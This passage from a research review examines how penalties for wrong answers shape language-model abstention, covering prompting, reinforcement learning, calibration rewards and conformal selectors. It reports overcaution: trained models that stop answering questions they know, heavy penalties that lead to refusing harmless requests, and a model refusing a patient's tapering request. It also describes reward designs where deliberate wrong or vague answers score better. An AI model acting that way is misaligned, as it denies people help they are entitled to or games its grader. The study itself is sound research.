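Changing the prompt without changing the payoffs had large effects on how often models answered. Zong and colleagues' full method, I-CALM, states the payoffs, asks for a confidence score and adds five principles about honesty, humility and evidence. With all three parts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions. Removing the principles raised this to about 69%, while removing the request for a confidence score instead lowered it to 25%. In a simpler prompt with no payoffs, adding permission to say "I don't know" cut the share of questions answered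 from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

A model that abstains because of the wording can still do so more often when its answer would have been wrong. Under the full method, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right, judging by the best guesses it gave after abstaining.

### Instructions and answer options

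In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Models could choose one of the remaining wrong options or abstain for 0 points. To separate ignorance from a failure to reject bad options, Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present.

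Even on these questions, every model sometimes chose a wrong option. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points changed how often they did so by at most 1.4 percentage points in any of the six models. Changing the wording of the instruction made a much larger difference. Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31% of the time when told only to maximize its expected score, and 9% when told to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Across the six models, the second instruction lowered the rate by 8 to 30 percentage points.

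However, the flat response to the penalty is weak evidence. The prompt set the reward for a correct answer at 4 points, so the break-even threshold rose only from 11% to 33%. Under every penalty, a model that was wrongly 60% sure of an option should have chosen it, and a model that recognized that every option was wrong should have abstained.

An extra answer option can have the opposite effect and make models abstain too much. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a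 placeholder for uncertainty". Adding an option had little effect on four-option questions, and in a separate test the tendency was weaker in larger models.

When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the questions the models had abandoned again, the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the models could have answered, but a model would also score 66% if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest, since guessing between true and false is right half the time. An agent that is 66% sure should abstain whenever the penalty is above about 2. These prompts stated no penalty, so the experiment shows that an extra option can trigger abstention, but not that most of the abstentions were unreasonable.

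### Could the wording change what the model believes?

The monotonicity test assumes that a model's credence in its answer stays the same when the threshold changes, but Moon acknowledges that it may not. If stating a threshold changes the model's credence, the model could apply each threshold correctly and still produce the reversals.

This reading is most plausible where the wording carries information. An instruction that mentions the possibility of no correct choice gives a model good reason to doubt the choices, and an "Unknown" option in a logic problem suggests that the premises may not settle the matter. A rational agent would lower its credence in both cases. The reading is much less plausible for Moon's trained models, because a request for a short reply would have to make a model sure of answers it had just declined to give.

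To explain the results, the threshold itself would have to change the models' beliefs by a large amount and in an odd direction. A strict threshold might suggest that the questions are difficult, but that would lower a model's credence and make it abstain more, whereas the 12 checkpoints abstained less. If a model declined a question at 50% and answered it at 90%, its credence would have to rise by more than 40 points because the examiner had become stricter. Smaller shifts could explain a reversal between neighbouring thresholds, such as 95% and 99%.

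In the experiment with stated probabilities, OLMo 3 relied mostly on the probability in the prompt, which should have held its belief nearly fixed, and it still responded too weakly to the threshold. Shifting beliefs therefore can't be the whole explanation. But with the probability supplied, it abstained more as the threshold rose, while on its own answers it abstained less. A change in belief could explain that difference, as could the different form of the task. Wang and colleagues' results count against a change in belief, because their models' stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose to 100. However, those were different models, and a model's stated confidence may not be the estimate it acts on.

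## What do language models learn when trained under heavy penalties?

Stating a penalty in a prompt often changes a model's answers very little, whereas applying it during training changes the model itself. Such training can teach a model to abstain on questions it would probably get wrong, but it can also teach it to abstain on every question, even ones it could answer.

### Training with three rewards

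In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do.

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the rewards to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. They call this Reinforced Hesitation.

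The training method has the model write several replies to the same question and compares each reply's score with the group's average. Suppose L = 5 and a group of eight replies contains five correct answers, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The average is (5 − 10 + 0)/8 = −0.625. The abstention scores 0, which is above the average, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on such questions. This is the right outcome, because only 71% of the model's answers were correct and it needs 83% to break even at L = 5.

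### Logic puzzles

The main experiment used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five to seven inhabitants and has to work out who is which. For each of six penalties, Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles.

The copy trained with L = 0 almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copies trained with L = 1, 2 and 5 got less than 2% wrong. They abstained on roughly 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

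At L = 10, training nearly failed. About a quarter of the way through, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By the end it had returned to about 10%, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones, and fewer than 1% of its replies were wrong. At L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. (These figures follow the paper's main text. A caption in its appendix gives higher error rates and implies that the L = 20 copy still answered some puzzles.)

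The L = 10 copy also abstained on some puzzles that the L = 0 copy could solve. In the most extreme cases, it abstained on 69–100% of attempts at puzzles that the L = 0 copy got right 86–100% of the time. Some of these abstentions were correct, because the threshold at L = 10 is 90.9%, so a model with an 86% chance of being right should abstain. But the L = 0 copy solved two of these puzzles every time, and the L = 10 copy still abstained on about 70% of its attempts at them.

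In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the model gave time or effort as the reason, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". That may reflect the prompt, which included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens (word fragments).

### Mathematics and medicine

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Each row in the table is a separately trained copy:

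| Training penalty L | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Training with the mildest penalty, L = 1, avoided the most errors for each correct answer lost. It removed almost half of the errors and lost less than one correct answer per hundred problems. Going from L = 5 to L = 10 lost 19 correct answers per hundred to avoid 2.5 errors, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 7.6 points, as it is at L = 10. When scored at L = 10, the copy trained with that penalty averaged +0.39 points per problem, and the copy trained without a penalty averaged −0.20.

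The L = 1 and L = 10 copies also tended to abstain when answering was not worth the risk. On the problems that the L = 1 copy usually declined, the L = 0 copy was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On those that the L = 10 copy usually declined, the L = 0 copy was right 75% of the time, so most of the withheld answers would probably have been right, but the chance of error was still too high to justify answering at that penalty.

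Medical questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and the small Qwen3-1.7B model knows much less about them. These are its results on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams:

| Training penalty L | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Average score at L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 50.1% | +0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | +0.10 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | +0.06 |
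| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | +0.02 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.4% | – | about 0 |

The copies behaved similarly on MedQA, whose longer questions they had not trained on. The L = 5 copy answered 5.6% of the questions and got 85.7% of those right. Eleven much larger models had never abstained on MedQA when a prompt merely stated the penalty.

At L = 10, the medical model abstained on almost every question. Judging by the abstention rate alone, this could be the best policy for a model that is rarely more than 90.9% sure of a medical fact, or it could be a training failure that hid some of the model's knowledge.

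### Asking again

Mohamadi and colleagues recommend asking again when a model replies "I don't know", since its replies vary and a later one may contain an answer. When they put each logic puzzle to the L = 1 copy up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer, correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and wrong or malformed replies rose from 3% to 7%.

That trade is good at L = 1, where it adds 15 correct answers and 4 errors per hundred puzzles, but it would lose points at any penalty above about 4. On MATH, the researchers asked the L = 10 copy first and passed each abstention to copies trained with smaller penalties, ending with the L = 0 copy. This gave 90.0% correct and 10.0% wrong answers, which would average −0.10 points at L = 10, compared with the +0.35 that the L = 10 copy earned alone in the same test. A heavy penalty in training therefore gives little protection if users or software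 keep asking until they get an answer.

### One model for every penalty

Training a separate copy for each penalty takes a lot of compute. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH, with the penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in each prompt. This model abstained more at higher stated penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate copies. A model trained with the penalty fixed at 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better.

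The average penalty matters because a model that ignores the number in the prompt is in effect trained under that average. It can do better only by learning to use the number, and this model learned to do so only slightly.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance report a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a confidence threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for an error to t/(1 − t). The model's abstention rate barely changed with t, and it abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty. The average penalty may explain this. Because t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, its average over all thresholds is infinite, so a model that ignored the stated threshold would do best to abstain on every question.

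Moon's training on four thresholds, described in the previous section, produced a stronger response, but only with one wording of the prompt.

### How training can end in silence

When the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 20, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 95.2% accurate. A half-trained model is well below that. If it is right 80% of the time, each answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2. "I don't know" scores higher, at 0, so training makes it more common.

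An extra penalty for bad formatting made this worse in the logic puzzles. A reply that ran past the length limit lost one and a half times the usual penalty, or 30 points at L = 20. At the start of training, about 90% of the model's replies to hard puzzles ran too long. The model could stop these losses much sooner by learning to abstain than by learning to solve the puzzles within the limit.

As the model abstains more, it gets less feedback on whether its answers have become good enough to earn points. If all eight replies in a group say "I don't know", they all score 0, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens in 78% of groups when the model abstains 97% of the time, in 92% when it abstains 99% of the time, and in more than 99% when it abstains 99.9% of the time. The L = 10 copy may have recovered because enough groups still contained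 an answer, and those answers were now right often enough to earn points.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyzed this process mathematically. Let a be the probability that the model answers, v the log-odds of answering, and m the expected score from answering. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, known as a KL penalty, and expect it to pull back a model that goes wrong. If β is the strength of this penalty and v₀ is the original value of v, training pushes v in proportion to

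a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, so both forces are then 2,500 times weaker. The KL penalty fails exactly when the developer needs it. (The logic-puzzle runs had no KL penalty, so only the part about the reward applies to them.)

A model stops answering questions it knows because it uses the same parameters for every question. If each question had its own v, training would find the right decision for each one. With shared parameters, when the average answer loses points, training lowers the model's tendency to answer every question, and it stops answering the easy ones along with the hard ones.

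Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. They tracked 500 of the easier questions. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

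A control run omitted the reward signal from the hard questions but was otherwise identical. The median stayed at 1.000. So the losses on hard questions had made the model stay silent on easy ones, and its silence in this case was a training failure rather than a sensible response to ignorance.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, although its average probability of answering the easier questions reached only 0.65. A collapse may therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training a model that had stopped answering for that long. They might also miss the collapse, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like steady improvement on the training curve.

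### When the size of the penalty disappears

GRPO, a widely used training method, divides the difference between each reply's score and the group average by the spread of the group's scores. This division can cancel the penalty the designer chose.

In a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer at a penalty of L = 20, the average score is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 6.61, so the wrong answer gets a training signal of −17.5/6.61 = −2.65. If the one answer is correct instead, its signal is +2.65. The two signals have the same size at any penalty, so once answers are rare, the model trains as if L were 1, with a threshold of 50%. It then learns to answer questions on which it is right 60% of the time, although the stated rule requires 95.2%.

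Che and colleagues confirmed on Qwen2.5-1.5B that the push on the model was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9 when answers were rare. A common remedy is to discard the groups in which every reply has the same score and draw new ones. They proved that this doesn't prevent the collapse, because it speeds up each training step but leaves the expected push per reply the same. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO without the division.

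### A penalty of 1 can be enough

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. They trained two small models on MedMCQA. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen3-4B got 67.5%.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
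| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough, but the pattern fits the theory of Che and colleagues, in which collapse is possible only if the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. Granite abstained on most questions in the two rows where its accuracy was below the threshold, and Qwen's accuracy was above it in every row. How heavy a penalty is therefore depends on what the model knows. But accuracy below the threshold doesn't make collapse inevitable. The medical model trained at L = 2 was right 48% of the time before training, below its threshold of 66.7%, and it still answered a fifth of the questions afterward.

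TruthRL, another method from 2025, uses the same three rewards with L fixed at 1. According to Che and colleagues, it reduced false answers without runaway refusal. They consider this consistent with their theory because the division in GRPO does no harm at L = 1, and TruthRL's training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned points on average.

*TIAR* (2026) tested a refinement of TruthRL in which abstaining earns more on harder questions. If a fraction p of the model's answers to a question are right, abstaining earns 1 − 2p. The change slightly improved the model's abstentions but lowered its accuracy by 0.76%. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, p is 25%, so each abstention earns 0.5. This raises the group average from −0.25 to 0. The correct answer is then 1 point above the average instead of 1.25, so the model learns less from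 a rare success.

### Warm-ups and smaller penalties

A model can also fail to learn to abstain because it almost never tries it. Jha and colleagues found this with Granite on MATH, where the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing an option. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of problems. At that rate, only about one group of eight in 400 contains an abstention. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained.

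Jha and colleagues then tried a warm-up, in which the model first learned from examples that included "I don't know". In one version, they attached this reply to a random 30% of the questions. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They count this as a partial success because errors had fallen by about half. But the warm-up also greatly reduced the number of correct answers. The model without a warm-up got 66% right and 34% wrong, which would score +0.32 per problem under the same rule, compared with −0.11 for the warmed-up model.

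A second version paired "I don't know" with the questions that the original model had got wrong. These made up about 60% of the examples, and the trained model abstained too often. With an abstention reward of 0, it abstained on 96% of the MATH problems.

In a different kind of warm-up, Mohamadi and colleagues briefly trained the MATH and medical models to finish in the required format before introducing the penalty for wrong answers. For the medical model, this raised the share of properly formatted replies from 58% to 98% and accuracy from 33% to 48%. This warm-up removes the losses caused by formatting but can't add missing knowledge, and the medical model still stopped answering at L = 10.

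Another approach, suggested by the theory, is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves. Answering gains points on average only while the penalty L is below the odds of being right, which are 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A schedule that stayed below this limit would avoid the condition for collapse, but it could reach a penalty of 99 only if the model was right more than 99% of the time on the training questions.

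### Training the confidence instead

As a remedy, Che and colleagues favour removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, which a proper scoring rule grades. Afterwards, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L). The model can't stop answering during training, so every attempt gives the grader an answer to mark, and the same model can be used with any penalty.

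Grading the confidence alone would encourage an unsure agent to give wrong answers on purpose. Under the Brier rule, an agent that is 30% sure of its best answer expects a score of −0.21 if it gives that answer and reports 30%, but it can get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method, RLCR, gives a reward of

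y − (r − y)²

where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that reports its credence p honestly expects p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the agent has no reason to be wrong on purpose.

The logarithmic rule fails here because its penalty is unlimited. An agent gets one point for a correct answer, plus a logarithmic score for its stated confidence. If it is 30% sure and answers honestly, its expected score is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31. If it deliberately answers wrongly with 0% confidence, it scores 0. The deliberate error is better for any agent less than about 65% sure.

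Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, after removing some of the supporting text. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The error was 0.37 with the usual reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost unchanged (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

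On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, better than 0.46 for ordinary training but much too large for a rule with a threshold of 99%. Che and colleagues also point out that because the expected reward is p², an agent with almost no chance of being right gains little by improving. Raising p from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points. They recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration.

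**A logarithmic rule with a cap.** Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, found a way to use the logarithmic rule. The model first gives its answer, and training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence. The model therefore can't earn points with a deliberate error. To avoid an infinite penalty, they clip the confidence at 0.1% and 99.9%, as described earlier for yes/no forecasts. (One formula printed in the paper would leave the penalty for false certainty infinite, but the text describes the cap at both ends.)

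The model reports its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. An ideal agent would choose 10 over 9 only when it was more than about 97.8% sure, so the capped penalty still discourages careless claims of certainty.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this training lowered the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63%. Before training, the model nearly always reported 8 or more, and afterwards it used much more of the scale. The error also fell on medical questions, from 0.448 to 0.115, but rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 0.282 to 0.293.

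**Averaging over penalties.** After their model failed to follow a stated threshold, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance had it report a confidence instead. They then averaged the scores that this confidence would earn at every threshold from 0 to 1, which applies Schervish's idea of averaging over many decisions to training. The average equals the RLCR reward if all thresholds have equal weight, and becomes a capped logarithmic rule if thresholds near 0 and 1 have more.

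Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The version with equal weights got 39.5% right, slightly more than the 36.1% for ordinary training, and its calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 90% of the time. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its confidence was less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones, ranking the right answer higher in 71% of pairs.

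Wu and colleagues also emphasize that the skill carried over to the factual questions in SimpleQA, where the small model's calibration error matched that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both errors were large, at about 0.45. Because the small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, an error that large means its stated confidence was still far too high.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained copies with an RLCR model on MATH. The two approaches scored almost the same at L = 0, but training a copy for the penalty worked better at L = 10. That copy got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, while the RLCR model with a 90.9% threshold got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong.

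The RLCR model's confidences seem to have been too coarse. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed its results by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and raising it to 91% removed almost half of its correct answers. Direct training can therefore be better when the designer knows the penalty in advance and the model is accurate enough for the training to work. An RLCR model can be used with several penalties, but its confidences must be finely graded near the threshold, and a large penalty pushes the threshold close to 100%, leaving only a narrow range above it.

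### Vague answers and needless refusals

A model can learn from a penalty only what the grader measures. Most of these experiments compared a short final answer with a key, so a vague reply earned nothing. A more lenient grader could make vagueness the better strategy. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a treaty dates from 1814 and 99% sure that it dates from the early nineteenth century. At L = 20, giving the exact year has an expected score of −3.2, while the vaguer reply has an expected score of +0.79 if the grader accepts it as correct. Replying vaguely would also lower the model's measured error rate.

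Che and colleagues limit their conclusions to answers that a program can check, partly because a language model used as a grader might sometimes give credit for hedged text. If it does, the scoring rule is no longer proper, and the distortion grows with the share of hedged replies that get credit.

Strict graders can mark correct answers wrong. On MATH, between 10% and 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the key only in notation. At L = 10, each of these correct answers lost 10 points, so the training partly penalized how the model wrote fractions.

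When the catastrophic error is helping with a harmful request, refusing takes the place of abstaining, and a heavy penalty has the same effect as it does on the alarm that goes off for everyone. Suppose helping with one harmful request is penalized as much as 999 needless refusals, and a model faces 10,000 requests that each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful. The model scores best by refusing all of them, which on average means refusing 9,980 harmless requests to stop 20 harmful ones.

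That follows from the designer's own numbers. Training could produce even more refusals if it spreads caution from one kind of request to another, as it did when losses on hard questions led the model to stop answering easy ones. A designer could check for this as Che and colleagues did, by removing the penalty signal from the dangerous requests and seeing whether the model starts answering the harmless ones again.

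## How should an evaluator score an error that must not happen?

In practice, any agent that answers questions about the world will sometimes be wrong, so a scoring rule can make a catastrophic error rarer but can eliminate it only by stopping the agent from answering. An evaluator can assign the error a finite penalty, ask the agent for probabilities and let whoever bears the loss decide, cap the share of answers that are wrong, or forbid certain acts. These options differ in how they treat an agent that doesn't answer.

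### The cost of silence

Most of the rules so far give 0 points for abstaining, as if silence did no harm. Suppose instead that abstaining loses s points. Answering is then better when p − (1 − p)L > −s, or equivalently when

p > (L − s)/(1 + L)

The agent should accept a chance of error of up to one minus this threshold, or (1 + s)/(1 + L). A penalty of s for silence therefore multiplies the acceptable risk by 1 + s.

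Suppose a helpline tells callers whether two medicines are safe to take together. A correct answer is worth $50. Failing to answer costs $200 on average, because some callers stop taking a drug they need, and a wrong answer costs $10,000. In units of $50, L = 200 and s = 4, so the helpline should answer when it is more than 97.5% sure. If it ignored the cost of not answering, the threshold would be 99.5%.

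The harm from silence matters even more when silence can lead to the same catastrophe. If silence causes the catastrophe one time in ten, then its expected loss, s, is L/10. As L grows, the threshold for answering approaches 90% instead of 100%, so even an enormous penalty doesn't justify withholding an answer that is 95% likely to be right.

Medical evidence suggests that s can be large. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and on 1,000 altered versions of them. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, so a system could be faulted for leaving out a necessary test as well as for recommending a dangerous drug. Following a model's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and doing nothing risked it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe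 errors were omissions. A rule that penalized only bad recommendations would give a perfect score to doing nothing. (The 37% probably overstates the harm of a model's "I don't know", since the doctor could still ask the specialist.)

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gives an example of such a silence. A patient who has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks for a tapering schedule. Claude Opus refused in all five graded responses, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When the prompt came from a psychiatrist describing a similar patient, Claude Opus provided a schedule every time. The right answer isn't obvious, because ten days is too short for a safe full taper, but a rule that scores only harmful statements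 would treat the refusal as free of risk.

The right finite penalty is hard to determine, which is the usual objection to setting one. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where meaningful penalties for errors and handovers are hard to work out. Franc and colleagues add that the two penalties may be in different units, such as injuries and minutes of delay. An infinite penalty doesn't avoid these difficulties, because it is also a choice of L, and a far less plausible one. An evaluator whose estimate of L is twice the true value halves the acceptable risk, while one who makes L infinite reduces it to zero.

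### Letting whoever bears the loss decide

A single penalty also can't suit everyone who uses the answer. Under a proper scoring rule for probabilities, the agent reports its credence and each user applies their own threshold. If the agent is 97% sure that two medicines are safe together, a student revising for an exam can use the answer, while the helpline should keep checking. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) separates these steps for language models, using one component to estimate confidence and a separate decision policy based on the user's utilities.

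With this arrangement, the evaluator doesn't need to know L when scoring the agent, and a user whose losses change doesn't need a new model. Its main weakness is that the probabilities must be accurate near the threshold. At L = 999, the user must be able to distinguish 99.8% from 99.95%, and few of the models discussed earlier report confidence that finely.

It also matters who sets the threshold. A company may lose customers whenever its software answers "I don't know" but pay nothing when a patient is harmed. Such a company would set the threshold too low for the patient, even if the software reports its probabilities honestly.

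### Training the model or checking its answers

A developer who wants a model to abstain can train the model itself or add a selector, a separate component that decides whether to release each answer. Terven and colleagues compared the two with Qwen3-14B. They trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, three times each. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions to judge whether an answer was right. Their baseline was a simpler filter that used the original model's judgment of each answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions.

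They tested everything at thresholds of 65% and 85%, on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. The scores are small because, on the scale described earlier, a correct answer earned only 1 − t points:

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
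| Best of the four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the simple filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Most of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two answers. None of the tested changes to reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain. The comparison was unequal because each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, although all twelve of those runs took 23.7 hours in total, compared with 1.9 hours for the three selector runs.

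On NQ-Open the selector again beat the filter, but it still scored below the always-abstain baseline. The researchers had trained and adjusted it on TriviaQA, and its confidence didn't carry over well enough to the new questions. Under heavier penalties, it rarely answered even TriviaQA questions. In a smaller test with 200 of them, it answered 10.3% at a threshold of 90% and 1.3% at 95%. The 95% threshold corresponds to a penalty of only L = 19.

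Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They trained models purely for accuracy, added an outside selector, and set its threshold so that the models answered the same share of questions as a model trained to abstain. Across three models and three sets of questions, their best selector averaged a selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, the method with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other methods.

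Training to abstain can look better than it is. TruthRL had a lower risk than a selector added to the original, untrained model because its answers were better, and ordinary training also improves answers. About 84% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, but a good selector did just as well at choosing which answers to withhold.

These results favour a selector but don't settle the question. In Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a copy trained for L = 10 did better than a model whose stated confidence was compared with a threshold afterwards. An outside selector is only as good as its confidence signal. The error rates are also far too high for a catastrophic error. About a quarter of the answers released by Zhang and colleagues' best selector were still wrong.

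### Capping the share of wrong answers

An evaluator who can't set a penalty for an error may still be able to say how often it is tolerable. The evaluator then caps selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, and the system answers as many questions as it can under the cap.

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to do this for an already trained classifier. The user chooses a cap, such as 1%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The method ranks a sample of labelled cases by confidence and tries a series of cut-offs. At each one, it counts the errors above the cut-off and calculates the highest true error rate that would produce so few errors with probability δ divided by the number of cut-offs tried. A cut-off passes if this upper bound is below the cap.

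They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, with a classifier that was 93.5% accurate and with δ = 0.1%:

| Cap on selective risk | Coverage on new images | Selective risk on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The confidence scores need to rank the answers well, but they don't have to be calibrated. If they rank the answers badly, the method may find no cut-off that meets the cap. The guarantee requires the sample and all future cases to be independent draws from the same source.

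Conformal abstention needs a slightly weaker assumption, which is that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In the version of Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, a language model produces several responses to each question, and the confidence score is the number of responses that agree with the main one. With n calibration questions and a cap of α, the method picks the lowest cut-off at which

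(wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The chance of releasing a wrong answer to the next question is then at most α. Because of the added 1, a cap of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration questions, even with a perfect record.

This guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so the particular set in use may give a risk above the cap. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe more cautious versions that hold with high probability.) The guarantee also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers only 2% of questions therefore meets a 1% cap even if half of its answers are wrong.

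Capping selective risk directly is harder because a stricter cut-off can raise the risk. Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and right. Releasing all five gives a risk of 20%, but releasing only the top three gives 33%. The standard conformal method can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases, as Angelopoulos (2026) notes in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed an exact example in which an earlier method for capping selective risk lets the risk exceed its target. Their own method starts from a cut-off that is safe by a known margin and relaxes it only as far as the margin allows.

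A cap also forces a minimum amount of silence. If a model would get a fraction μ of all questions wrong, then even a perfect selector, which withholds only wrong answers, must decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the questions, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, points out. With μ = 24% and a cap of 10%, this is 15.6%. Real selectors have to decline more, and how many more depends on the confidence signal. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), one model could answer only 0.9% of a set of science questions under a 10% cap when a selector used the average likelihood of the answer's text. When the model verified its own answers instead, coverage rose to 46.3%.

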